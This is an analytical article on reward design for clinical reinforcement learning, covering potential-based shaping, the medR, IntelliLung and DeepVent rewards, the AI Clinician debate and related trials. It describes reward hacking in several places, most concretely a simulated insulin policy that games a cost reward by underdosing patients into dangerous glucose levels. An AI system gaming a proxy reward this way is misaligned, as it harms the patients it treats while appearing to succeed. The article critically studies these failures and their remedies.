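With a γ of 0.99 per hour, the final reward B must be at least 100 times the reward for one stable hour to remove the incentive to delay discharge. If each stable hour earns 1 point and B is 50, the agent earns 50 points by discharging the patient immediately and about 91 by waiting another stable week.

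Complications do not necessarily remove the incentive to wait. If each extra hour carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death (about 15% over a week) and death brings no reward, waiting still gives a higher expected reward whenever B is below 91.

*medR*, released in February 2026, calls this behavior reward hacking and attributes it to programs trained on simple mixes of intermediate and final rewards. Its evidence is a set of correlations between each reward function's total over recorded hospital stays, most of which were not guided by an algorithm, and two measures of how the stay went. The simple rewards often correlated well with the survival measure but poorly with a measure of efficient improvement. Because these scores come from applying reward functions to clinicians' past decisions, they don't show what happens to patients treated by a policy that has learned to wait.

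Both correlations have simpler explanations. The simple rewards include survival, so they correlate with the survival measure almost by definition, as *medR* acknowledges. The efficiency measure is the change in a patient's readings minus a penalty for the dose. Any reward for stable hours gives many bonuses to a patient who is stable throughout a stay, but that patient's readings show no change, so the reward will tend to correlate weakly with the efficiency measure.

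The survival measure is also a questionable way to detect this problem. As printed, the formula gives 1 for survival and adds up to 1 more for the share of the stay in which a severity score remains within two points of its value on admission. It uses the absolute difference, so a large improvement counts the same as a large deterioration. A survivor who stays as ill as on admission can therefore score the full 2, more than one who recovers quickly.

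*medR* cites the low off-policy scores of the simple rewards as further proof, but a low score does not show whether a policy prolonged patients' stays. A more direct test would compare how long simulated patients stay in intensive care under each policy. The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, and *medR*'s correlations are consistent with it, but nobody has yet shown that it changes how a clinical policy behaves.

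### Rewards for change that cancel out

The usual remedy is to reward changes in the patient's condition rather than the condition itself, but this works only if losses count as much as gains. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a well-known failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20–50 metres in radius around its starting point. Lee and colleagues' saturation reward has a similar gap when a patient's saturation falls from 96% to 85%.

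Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising each state s is. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is then

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose treatment starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_N after N steps. Discounting each extra reward and adding them up gives

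$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If G is the return without the extra rewards, the new return is

$$G' = G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

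If the potential is zero wherever treatment ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The policy does not affect the patient's starting state, so this term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

For example, if the potential is saturation and there is no discounting, moving a patient from 85% to 94%, then to 96% and back to 85%, earns 9 + 2 − 11 = 0 points, so repeating the cycle gains nothing.

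Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some problems, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Klassen adds that a potential shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. An ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, because the program would then hardly need to look ahead.

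The guarantee covers only the policy that is best in theory, and a program trained on limited records may still learn a different one. Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward, so if that reward omits lung injury, the shaped reward does too.

The potential assigned to the end of treatment is easy to overlook, but it can make an agent prefer a worse outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and another earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the totals are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward for any discount factor γ above about 0.1. In a hospital, that ending could be a patient who dies suddenly with excellent blood results. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at the end of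 every episode, including episodes that stop only because the record ends.

### *medR* without a survival reward

*medR* uses the same kind of difference but leaves out the original reward. Its developers, like Yousuf and colleagues, consider survival a poor signal to learn from, so they use it only to judge reward functions. Their reward is the change in the potential minus a penalty for treatment intensity. They acknowledge that they borrow the form of potential-based shaping for a different purpose.

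Without an original reward, G is zero, and the health part of the return is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N,N)-\Phi(s_0,0)$$

If the final potential were zero, as Grześ's condition requires, the health part would be the same for every policy, and only the treatment penalty would distinguish them. *medR* therefore needs a final potential above zero, which becomes the goal of training. Its proof includes the final potential.

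This removes the reward for waiting. In the sample rewards for sepsis and ventilation, the potential is a health score between 0 and 1 that halves every 48 hours. Combined with a γ of 0.99, this decay halves the value of ending in a given condition about every 28 hours, so each extra hour without improvement lowers it by 2.4%.

But the health part now depends only on the patient's first and last states and on when treatment ends. *medR*'s sepsis records stop 48 hours after diagnosis. Two patients with the same readings at the start and in the last hour get the same health part, even if one had dangerously low blood pressure for most of the time between. A policy could in principle neglect the middle of the episode and correct the readings just before the end, much as the heparin pump does before each test. The treatment penalty would not discourage this neglect and could even reward it.

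Early endings are a more serious problem, because the sample function for ventilation has no term for death. The table shows the function applied to two invented patients with fresh measurements. A higher SOFA score means worse organ failure, and lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. The sedation score runs from −5 (unresponsive) through 0 (awake and calm) to +4 (combative).

| | Dies after 24 hours | Recovers by 72 hours |
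|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 55 | 80 |
| SOFA | 14 | 3 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 6 | 1 |
| pH | 7.20 | 7.40 |
| SpO2 | 85% | 97% |
| Carbon dioxide (mmHg) | 55 | 40 |
| Sedation score | −5 | 0 |
| Health score | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Factor for time | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Final contribution to return | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If both patients started in the same condition, the death contributes more to the return than the recovery does. The treatment penalty adds up over time, so it would usually widen the gap. The reward can therefore rank a quick death above a slow recovery, but this does not show that *medR*'s trained policies hasten death. They learned by a method that keeps them close to what clinicians did.

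The sample function also gives a recovered patient almost no credit for being awake and calm, because its target is light sedation, although patients generally need to wake up before they can come off a ventilator. It gives higher scores for lower carbon dioxide, even below the normal range of 35–45 mmHg given in its comments. A policy could raise this score by using larger or faster breaths to lower carbon dioxide, although the separate score for acidity would limit the gain.

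The freshness weight also makes the health score depend on when blood was last tested. If the recovered patient's lactate, pH and carbon dioxide results were eight hours old at the end, the score would be 0.53 instead of 0.73. A blood test in the last hour would raise it to 0.73 without any change in the patient. The policy cannot order that test, but staff often take a blood sample after changing ventilator settings, so a late change of settings could be credited with the rise in score from the test that follows.

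### IntelliLung's hourly penalty

Yousuf and colleagues dealt with the incentive to wait by deducting one point for every hour on the ventilator. The range reward is at most one point per hour, so the sum of the two is never positive. A policy therefore cannot raise its score by keeping a patient ventilated just to collect points for readings in range.

On its own, however, this makes every ending attractive, including death. The third term in the reward, for ventilator-free days, has to make up the difference. For a patient who comes off the ventilator for good and survives to day 28, the reward for each hour is

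$$r = r_{\text{range}}-1+w\,\frac{28-D}{28}$$

where D is the number of days on the ventilator and w is the weight on ventilator-free days. A patient who dies on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days, so the last term is zero. Yousuf and colleagues pay the ventilator-free-day term at every hourly step, not once at the end.

The table gives the total return from the first hour, using the project's γ of 0.99 and assuming that half of the weighted readings are in range in every case. Only the outcome and the length of treatment differ.

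| Weight w | Dies after 1 day | Survives, off after 1 day | Survives, off after 7 days | Survives, off after 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −10.7 | −2.4 | −16.3 | −48.5 |
| 1 | −10.7 | 10.0 | 20.4 | −46.4 |
| 5 | −10.7 | 92.6 | 264.9 | −32.1 |
| 10 | −10.7 | 196.0 | 570.6 | −14.3 |
| 20 | −10.7 | 402.6 | 1,182.0 | 21.4 |

A death after one day scores higher than survival after 27 days on the ventilator unless the weight is above about 11. Better readings in the survivor would lower this threshold. If 80% of the survivor's weighted readings and 30% of the dying patient's were in range, a weight of 1.4 would be enough.

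Yousuf and colleagues vary the weight in one experiment but do not state the value used for their main results. Those results suggest it was low. They estimate the recorded clinicians' average return at −8.83, and the recorded episodes last about 97 hours on average. For a patient who comes off the ventilator alive after four days, with half of the weighted readings in range, the return would be close to that average at a weight of 0.4 and about 550 at a weight of 11. This estimate is rough because it treats one patient as typical, but even a weight of 1 would be hard to reconcile with a negative average.

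At a weight of 0.4, the early death in the table scores higher than survival after either 7 or 27 days of ventilation. Even if all the dying patient's readings were out of range, the return would be −21.4, well above the −48.5 for survival after 27 days.

A higher weight creates the opposite problem. At a weight of 5, the total reward for a survivor who comes off the ventilator after seven days is almost three times the total for one who comes off after a single day. Yousuf and colleagues argue that rewarding ventilator-free days every hour does not favor longer episodes, because the hourly reward falls to zero as ventilation approaches the 28-day limit. But a longer episode also includes more hours of reward. Without discounting, the total for D days of ventilation is proportional to D(28 − D), which rises until day 14. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total peaks after seven or eight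 days.

In this example, no single weight fixes both problems. The weight must exceed 11 for survival after 27 days to score higher than an early death, but stay below about 0.74 for one day on the ventilator to score higher than seven. Giving the reward for ventilator-free days once, at the end, would avoid the rise towards the middle. Yousuf and colleagues tried this and found the results very sensitive to the weight, since a high weight made the hourly rewards insignificant and a low one had little influence on early decisions.

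They checked their reward by correlating the program's value estimates with episode length, and counted a negative correlation as a good sign. The correlation was −0.33 using their reward and −0.31 using a reward based only on mortality. This check cannot distinguish patients who recovered quickly from those who died quickly, because both have short episodes.

None of this shows that IntelliLung's policy shortens lives. It chooses ventilator settings, not when to remove the breathing tube, and a perverse incentive can have little effect on the versions that stay close to clinicians' past choices. The incentive is most dangerous for patients likely to need weeks of ventilation, because their treatment would incur the most hourly penalties.

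### When ending early pays

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) directly addressed the same incentive in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, where they trained insulin policies on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy lost points according to how risky the patient's glucose was. Because the reward was always negative, the policy could stop losing points soonest by ending the simulation, which happened when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. The highest-scoring policy would therefore have driven patients to those extremes.

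Fox and colleagues anticipated this and deducted 100,000 points whenever a simulation ended that way. They scaled the risk so that the controller loses 25 points for each step at a glucose level of 70 or 280 mg/dL. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, staying at such a level indefinitely loses 25/(1 − 0.99), or 2,500 points. The 100,000-point penalty is 40 times as large, and it exceeds the total loss from any future in which the average step loses less than 1,000 points.

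When Fox and colleagues later adapted trained policies to new patients, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 points to every reward. The policy then receives 75 points per step when a patient is at 280 mg/dL, so continuing yields a higher return than ending. They reported that this made returns more consistent during training.

Adding a constant reward to every step is safe here because diabetes treatment has no good early ending. Patients do not recover and leave, so the constant only encourages the policy to keep them alive. In mechanical ventilation, the same constant would reward keeping patients on the ventilator. Ventilation can end early because the patient recovers or because the patient dies, and neither an hourly bonus nor an hourly penalty distinguishes between the two.

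A penalty can also grow with the time left in the episode. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another study of simulated diabetes, scales its penalty this way so that stopping early is always worse than continuing. A designer could do the same in IntelliLung by penalizing a death one point for every hour left of the 28 days. The early death in the table would then score −89.2. At a weight of 0.4, the outcomes would rank as a doctor would want, with one day of ventilation first, then seven days, then 27, and death last.

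Late deaths would still be penalized too lightly. Discounted to the first hour, a death on the ventilator after 27 days would score about −50, barely below the −48.5 for survival after 27 days. Adding a large fixed penalty for death, as Fox and colleagues did, would separate death from survival more clearly in decisions made shortly before the death. It would barely affect decisions at the start of treatment, because with a γ of 0.99 per hour, a 1,000-point penalty on day 27 is worth only about 1.5 points on day one.

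## Glucose, blood pressure and sepsis

Researchers have reused the diabetes simulator from Fox and colleagues' study as a test for reward hacking. It provides the clearest medical example so far, because the policy can try any dose and researchers can compare the proxy reward directly with the patient's health. Sepsis policies learn from hospital records instead. When one recommends something odd, the cause could be gaming, sparse data or confounding, which occurs when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the patient's outcome.

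### Saving money on insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so glucose builds up in their blood unless they take insulin. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures and death. In the simulator, a virtual patient eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose.

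Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit caused by low glucose at $1,350. In their version, where health risk was the proxy, larger neural networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. At these prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have given more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented. Behavior sometimes changed abruptly at a certain network size in their traffic and epidemic simulations, but not in the glucose simulation.

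Laidlaw and colleagues' reversed version, with cost as the proxy, is more worrying for medicine because the patient's health suffers. Their true reward was a standard measure of health risk. They started with a base policy that imitates a PID controller, a common engineering device that sets the dose from the current error in glucose, the accumulated error and the rate of change. They then trained one policy on cost and another on health risk. The table gives each policy's median health score over five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

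| Policy | Health score | Average per five-minute step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on health risk | −43,400 | −7.5 |
| Base policy | −72,600 | −12.6 |
| Trained on cost | −599,000 | −104 |

The last column assumes that each score is a plain sum over 5,760 steps, or 20 days. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives this length for the simulator. On Fox and colleagues' risk scale, a loss of 104 points per step corresponds to a steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL, whereas doctors usually aim for 70–180 mg/dL.

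The cost score moved in the opposite direction. Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies trained on a proxy mostly reached situations with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Pan and colleagues' prices suggest why this happens with insulin. For a patient who uses 50 units a day and has a 5% chance of an emergency visit for low glucose during the 20 days, the expected cost is $320 for insulin and $67.50 for the visit. If the policy gives no insulin, both costs fall to zero.

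A real patient without insulin would soon develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and need expensive hospital care. If the proxy includes only the cost of visits caused by low glucose, as those prices suggest, it is an incomplete measure even of cost. Death adds no further cost either, because in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version the reward is zero at every step after a patient dies.

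Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at any moment, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A nurse who checked one dose at a time could easily miss the problem because the shortfall builds up over many doses.

This case clearly meets all four conditions for gaming. Neither confounding nor sparse data can explain it, because the policy chose the doses itself and could try more whenever needed. But the evidence comes only from simulation, and Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned the training partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur without safeguards. The result shows that a policy can game a cost reward, but not how often a clinical developer would run into the problem. Later studies, including those by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, use the simulator mainly to test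 remedies.

Health systems have used cost as a proxy for health. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that selected US patients for extra care according to their predicted costs. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm predicted costs and did not learn a treatment policy, so this was a poorly chosen proxy and not a case of gaming.

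### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Blood vessels relax and leak, and blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when.

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski's group published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, learned a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors from the MIMIC-III records. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. It recommends less fluid than the clinicians in the records gave, and it recommends vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses.

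The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice by arguing that long-term survival is what matters to patients. They warn that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and note that experienced clinicians tell junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

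*medR* argues for a shorter horizon because penalizing a death 60 days after discharge might train the policy against stabilizing and discharging patients. Its baseline rewards therefore count survival only to discharge from intensive care. But late deaths unrelated to treatment mostly add noise, which more data can reduce, whereas a short horizon leaves out late harm caused by treatment. For a policy that controls fluids, which can damage organs slowly, 90 days seems the safer choice.

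### What the critics found

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They were concerned about short-term goals, especially avoiding low blood pressure, which a reward based on survival does not score directly. They cited the usual target of at least 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat). They then plotted the treatment of one patient whose pressure stayed around 50 for more than ten hours, alongside the doses their own version of the policy suggested.

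Komorowski and colleagues reply that one patient is weak evidence and that the critics had trained a different model. That model used data only from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, which leaves out the important decision of whether to start a drug at all. Komorowski's group also notes that the patient's own clinicians had barely raised the vasopressor dose during those ten hours, which is very unusual, and suspects that the reason is missing from the records.

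These are fair objections to the example, but the last one also points to a weakness in the training data. If clinicians tolerate low blood pressure mainly in patients who otherwise look well, most of those patients will survive, and the records will make leaving it untreated look good for survival. Because of this confounding, a policy trained on the records could recommend no treatment for a patient who urgently needs it, even if the reward is sound.

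In another criticism, Jeter and colleagues found that the method used to evaluate the AI Clinician usually scored a policy of never giving either drug above the clinicians' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accept that this happens because the method counts only patients whose actual treatment matched the policy being scored, and patients who received neither drug were the healthiest. But they argue that the AI Clinician cannot benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than the clinicians gave.

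That rules out a simple bias towards no treatment, but a bias towards low doses of vasopressor could remain. Patients on low doses are generally less ill than patients on high doses, so a policy that favors low doses might look better than it is.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that the system recommends vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the records had received none. Komorowski and colleagues replied that clinicians' decisions are not necessarily the right standard, and cited a randomized trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. But the patients in that trial had low blood pressure, so the trial does not support giving the drugs to patients with normal blood pressure.

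A larger trial, CLOVERS, came closer to testing the general strategy. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) reports that it randomized 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the less-fluid group and 14.9% of the more-fluid group had died before they could go home, a difference well within chance. No learned policy chose the doses, so the trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, but the result makes a large average benefit from its general approach less likely.

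Sparse data may explain some of the stranger recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues limited the policy to treatments that clinicians had chosen relatively often. But in 237 of the 750 states, almost a third, at most 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended action, so the estimated benefit may be based on few patients.

Gaming is the least likely of the three explanations. The reward is close to the true objective, although it ignores how well survivors recover. Because the study used only old records, there is no evidence that the policy raises survival, let alone that it does so at the patient's expense in some other way. Komorowski and colleagues say that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

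### Four unsafe decisions

The group's later paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), checked the AI Clinician for decisions that most doctors would consider dangerous. Experts defined four scenarios, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. The group then counted how often clinicians and the policy made each decision across 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. They used central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needed fluid.

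| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
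| Mean pressure at least 75 mmHg, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in three scenarios. In the scenario of low pressure with low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079, or 6.6% fewer. This partly answers Jeter and colleagues, because the policy left very low pressure untreated less often than clinicians had. However, the policy would still leave many such patients untreated.

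Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision in the records. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians and just under 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician.

The retrained policy also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which is plausible. But in the first scenario, any dose of vasopressor avoids the penalty, even one too small to help, so a policy could lower the count of unsafe decisions without making the patient safer. Checking how blood pressure changed after similar doses in the records would help to distinguish these explanations.

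Clinicians left more than half of the very low pressures untreated. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, and others may have been reasonable. Festor and colleagues found that patients who received "unsafe" care in the first scenario tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and were less often sedated, so clinicians may have accepted low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, despite attempts to exclude them. In the second scenario, doctors sometimes raise pressure deliberately, for example after certain brain haemorrhages.

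This supports the confounding explanation. The records do not fully show why clinicians withheld treatment, and the policy learned from the outcomes of those decisions. The study did not measure whether patients fared worse after decisions labelled unsafe, so its counts show how well each policy agreed with expert rules, not how many patients would have been harmed.

Festor and colleagues used old records to estimate a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. *medR* reports that earlier sepsis work gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death. On that scale, 99.5 would mean that about one patient in 400 dies, and 0 would mean that half do. Actual mortality in the original AI Clinician data was 22.5%, so these values are not believable as forecasts of survival.

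### A bonus for 70–80 mmHg

A designer who wants the policy to respond to low blood pressure might add a reward for normal readings. *medR* gives the example of one point whenever mean pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg, and warns that this would probably lead to reward hacking because it favors actions that raise pressure directly.

Vasopressors are the obvious choice. Mean arterial pressure depends approximately on blood flow, the resistance of the blood vessels and central venous pressure:

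$$\text{mean arterial pressure} \approx \text{flow}\times\text{resistance}+\text{central venous pressure}$$

Suppose a patient has a blood flow of 6 litres a minute, a resistance of 10 units and a central venous pressure of 6 mmHg. The mean pressure is 66 mmHg, which meets the usual target but earns no bonus. A vasopressor raises the resistance to 13 units, which reduces the flow to 5.2 litres a minute. The pressure rises to about 74 mmHg and earns a point at every step, although the organs receive 13% less blood.

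The drug does not always reduce blood flow. Komorowski and colleagues note that norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor in sepsis, can also return pooled blood from the veins to the circulation. Flow may then rise, and the patient may actually improve. The bonus is the same whether or not the patient improves, so it does not steer training toward the patients and doses for which the drug helps.

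The lower limit of 70 makes this worse. A patient at 67 has an acceptable pressure by the usual standard, but the policy can get more reward by starting or increasing a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm and cut off blood supply to the fingers or gut. The upper limit of 80 gives some protection against very high doses.

Trials provide little reason to aim for higher blood pressure. *High versus Low Blood-Pressure Target in Patients with Septic Shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) randomized 776 patients to a mean arterial pressure of 80–85 or 65–70 mmHg. By 28 days, 36.6% of the high-target group and 34.0% of the low-target group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New cases of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, were more common with the high target (6.7% compared with 2.8%). *Effect of Reduced Exposure to Vasopressors on 90-Day Mortality*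 (Lamontagne, Richards-Belle and colleagues, 2020) compared a target of 60–65 mmHg with usual care in patients aged 65 or over. By 90 days, 41.0% had died with the lower target and 43.8% with usual care, a difference that could also be due to chance. In both trials, clinicians rather than algorithms adjusted the drugs.

These two trials show that a policy could collect many more points by raising patients' blood pressure from 65 to 75 mmHg without any established benefit to them. Komorowski and colleagues cite the first trial as evidence that targeting blood pressure can worsen long-term survival, which is more than its results support.

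Under *medR*'s own reward for improvement, the policy would earn points only once for raising blood pressure, not at every step. But a rise caused by a vasopressor still counts as an improvement, so the treatment penalty has to be large enough to discourage unnecessary doses and small enough to allow necessary ones.

The warning is based on how the drugs work, and no published experiment shows a trained policy exploiting this bonus. It applies only if the policy controls vasopressors. *medDreamer* uses the same range in its ventilation reward, but its policy controls the ventilator, not vasopressors. Its risk is closer to confounding, because a clinician may raise the pressure with a drug while the resulting reward is attributed to the ventilator settings chosen at the same time.

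### Tight glucose control

The best evidence that a plausible target can harm patients comes from trials in which clinicians pursued the target themselves. High blood glucose is common in intensive care and is associated with worse outcomes. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (Van den Berghe et al., 2001) reported that keeping glucose at normal levels reduced deaths in a surgical unit at one Belgian hospital, and many other hospitals adopted the practice.

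The NICE-SUGAR trial tested intensive glucose control on a much larger scale. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (2009) reports results for 6,104 adults. Staff aimed for 81–108 mg/dL in one group and 180 or less in the other. The tighter target lowered average glucose to 115 mg/dL, compared with 144 in the other group.

By 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the tight target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. This difference was statistically significant and amounts to about one extra death for every 38 patients given the tight target. Severe hypoglycaemia, a glucose of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the comparison group. The hypoglycaemia probably contributed to the extra deaths, but the trial cannot prove that it caused them.

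A reward based on average glucose would have favored the tight target. Adding a penalty for very low glucose might have corrected this, and a later trial suggests that better control can avoid most of the harm. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, guided insulin doses in the tight-control group with a computer algorithm that was not learned by reinforcement. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred in only 1.0% of that group, compared with 0.7% of patients under looser control. However, the better glucose readings did not improve survival, with death rates at 90 days of 10.5% and 10.1% respectively.

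### Higher haemoglobin in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so patients become anaemic. Those with lower haemoglobin tend to have more heart disease and die sooner. Epoetin alfa, a manufactured form of the hormone, reliably raises haemoglobin, so it seemed reasonable to aim for a nearly normal level.

Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006) tested this in the CHOIR trial, reported in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*. They randomized 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre. Clinicians adjusted the epoetin alfa dose to reach the target. The main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure.

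| Result | Target 13.5 g/dL (715 patients) | Target 11.3 g/dL (717 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a main-outcome event | 125 | 97 |
| Deaths | 52 | 36 |

The risk of a main-outcome event was 34% higher with the higher target (confidence interval 3% to 74%). The difference in deaths alone was not statistically significant. Quality of life improved by a similar amount in both groups, so the higher target brought no quality-of-life benefit to offset the added risk. The investigators stopped the trial early, and slightly more patients in the high-target group had already had coronary bypass surgery, so the true increase in risk may be smaller.

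The way doctors pursued the target may have contributed to the harm. If haemoglobin stays low, the obvious response is to raise the dose, so the patients who respond least, often the sickest, receive the most drug. Later analyses of CHOIR linked high doses to worse outcomes, but the doses were not randomly assigned, so these analyses cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness that made it work poorly.

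## Changing the reward and limiting the policy

Developers have two main ways to prevent such harms. They can reward something closer to the patient's health, or they can limit what a policy may do to earn its reward. No published trial has tested either approach by treating patients with a learned policy, so the evidence comes from old records and simulations.

### Survival, ventilator-free days or physiology

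Kondrup and colleagues designed DeepVent to control the first 72 hours of ventilation but based its final reward on survival at 90 days, so that training would count complications that appear later. A policy that keeps oxygenation up for three days while severely damaging the lungs should lose this reward. But DeepVent discounts future rewards heavily, so survival has little influence on early decisions, which depend largely on the intermediate reward.

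That reward is the change in a modified APACHE II score, which adds up how far a patient's measurements lie from healthy values. Kondrup and colleagues removed FiO2 and breathing rate from the score because including them might have favored normal-looking settings for patients who needed different ones. The nine remaining items include blood pressure, acidity and consciousness, but not oxygenation, so raising saturation alone does not improve the score. The policy could still improve it in other ways, such as by choosing larger breaths, which clear more carbon dioxide and can bring an acidic patient's pH closer to normal even if they stretch the lungs.

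The intermediate reward also omits the discount factor that Ng and colleagues include in their shaping formula. With a γ of 0.75, an improvement of 10 points followed by an equal relapse at the next step yields 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points before scaling, so the policy is rewarded for a temporary improvement. As printed, the reward formula also gives points when the score rises, although a higher score means a sicker patient. This is presumably a slip, since the paper describes a reward for improvement, but anyone who copies the formula would need to reverse the sign.

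Yousuf and colleagues prefer ventilator-free days, which combine deaths with time on the ventilator. They argue that this measure reflects the quality of ventilation more directly than deaths alone, and that getting a patient off the ventilator sooner is a benefit even if it saves no lives. The ARMA and ART trials offer some support for this measure. In both, the group with fewer deaths also had more ventilator-free days, whereas in ART the group with better oxygenation had more deaths.

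Yousuf and colleagues define ventilator-free days in a way that can score a patient who dies above one who survives. Some researchers count zero ventilator-free days for anyone who dies before day 28. Yousuf and colleagues count the days between coming off the ventilator and death, to distinguish patients who die after coming off from those who die on the ventilator. A patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 20 therefore gets 15 days, the same as a patient who comes off on day 13 and survives. A survivor who needs 20 days of ventilation gets eight.

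With Yousuf and colleagues' reward, the program's value estimates followed the safe ranges more closely than with a reward for survival alone. A reward that combined survival and safe ranges is a fairer comparison, and it gave a correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.37 for theirs. But the combined reward added 100 points for survival and subtracted 100 for death, while readings in range added at most one point an hour. In an episode of average length, the difference between survival and death is worth about 76 points at the first hour, and moving from half to all of the weighted readings in range is worth about 31. A smaller reward for survival might have raised the combined reward's correlation.

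Yousuf and colleagues also note that 0.37 is about what they found with no reward for ventilator-free days. The test therefore measures how much the safe ranges influence the program. A reward for safe ranges alone would be the easiest version to game, and it would pass the test just as well.

*medR* has language models write candidate reward functions and uses survival only to judge them. It argues that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so a program that learns from deaths can credit treatments that made no difference, an error it calls "superstitious learning". It also argues that a training signal should use only information available at the time of the decision. This argument is weak, because every reward arrives after the decision it judges, and only the policy's inputs have to be available in time.

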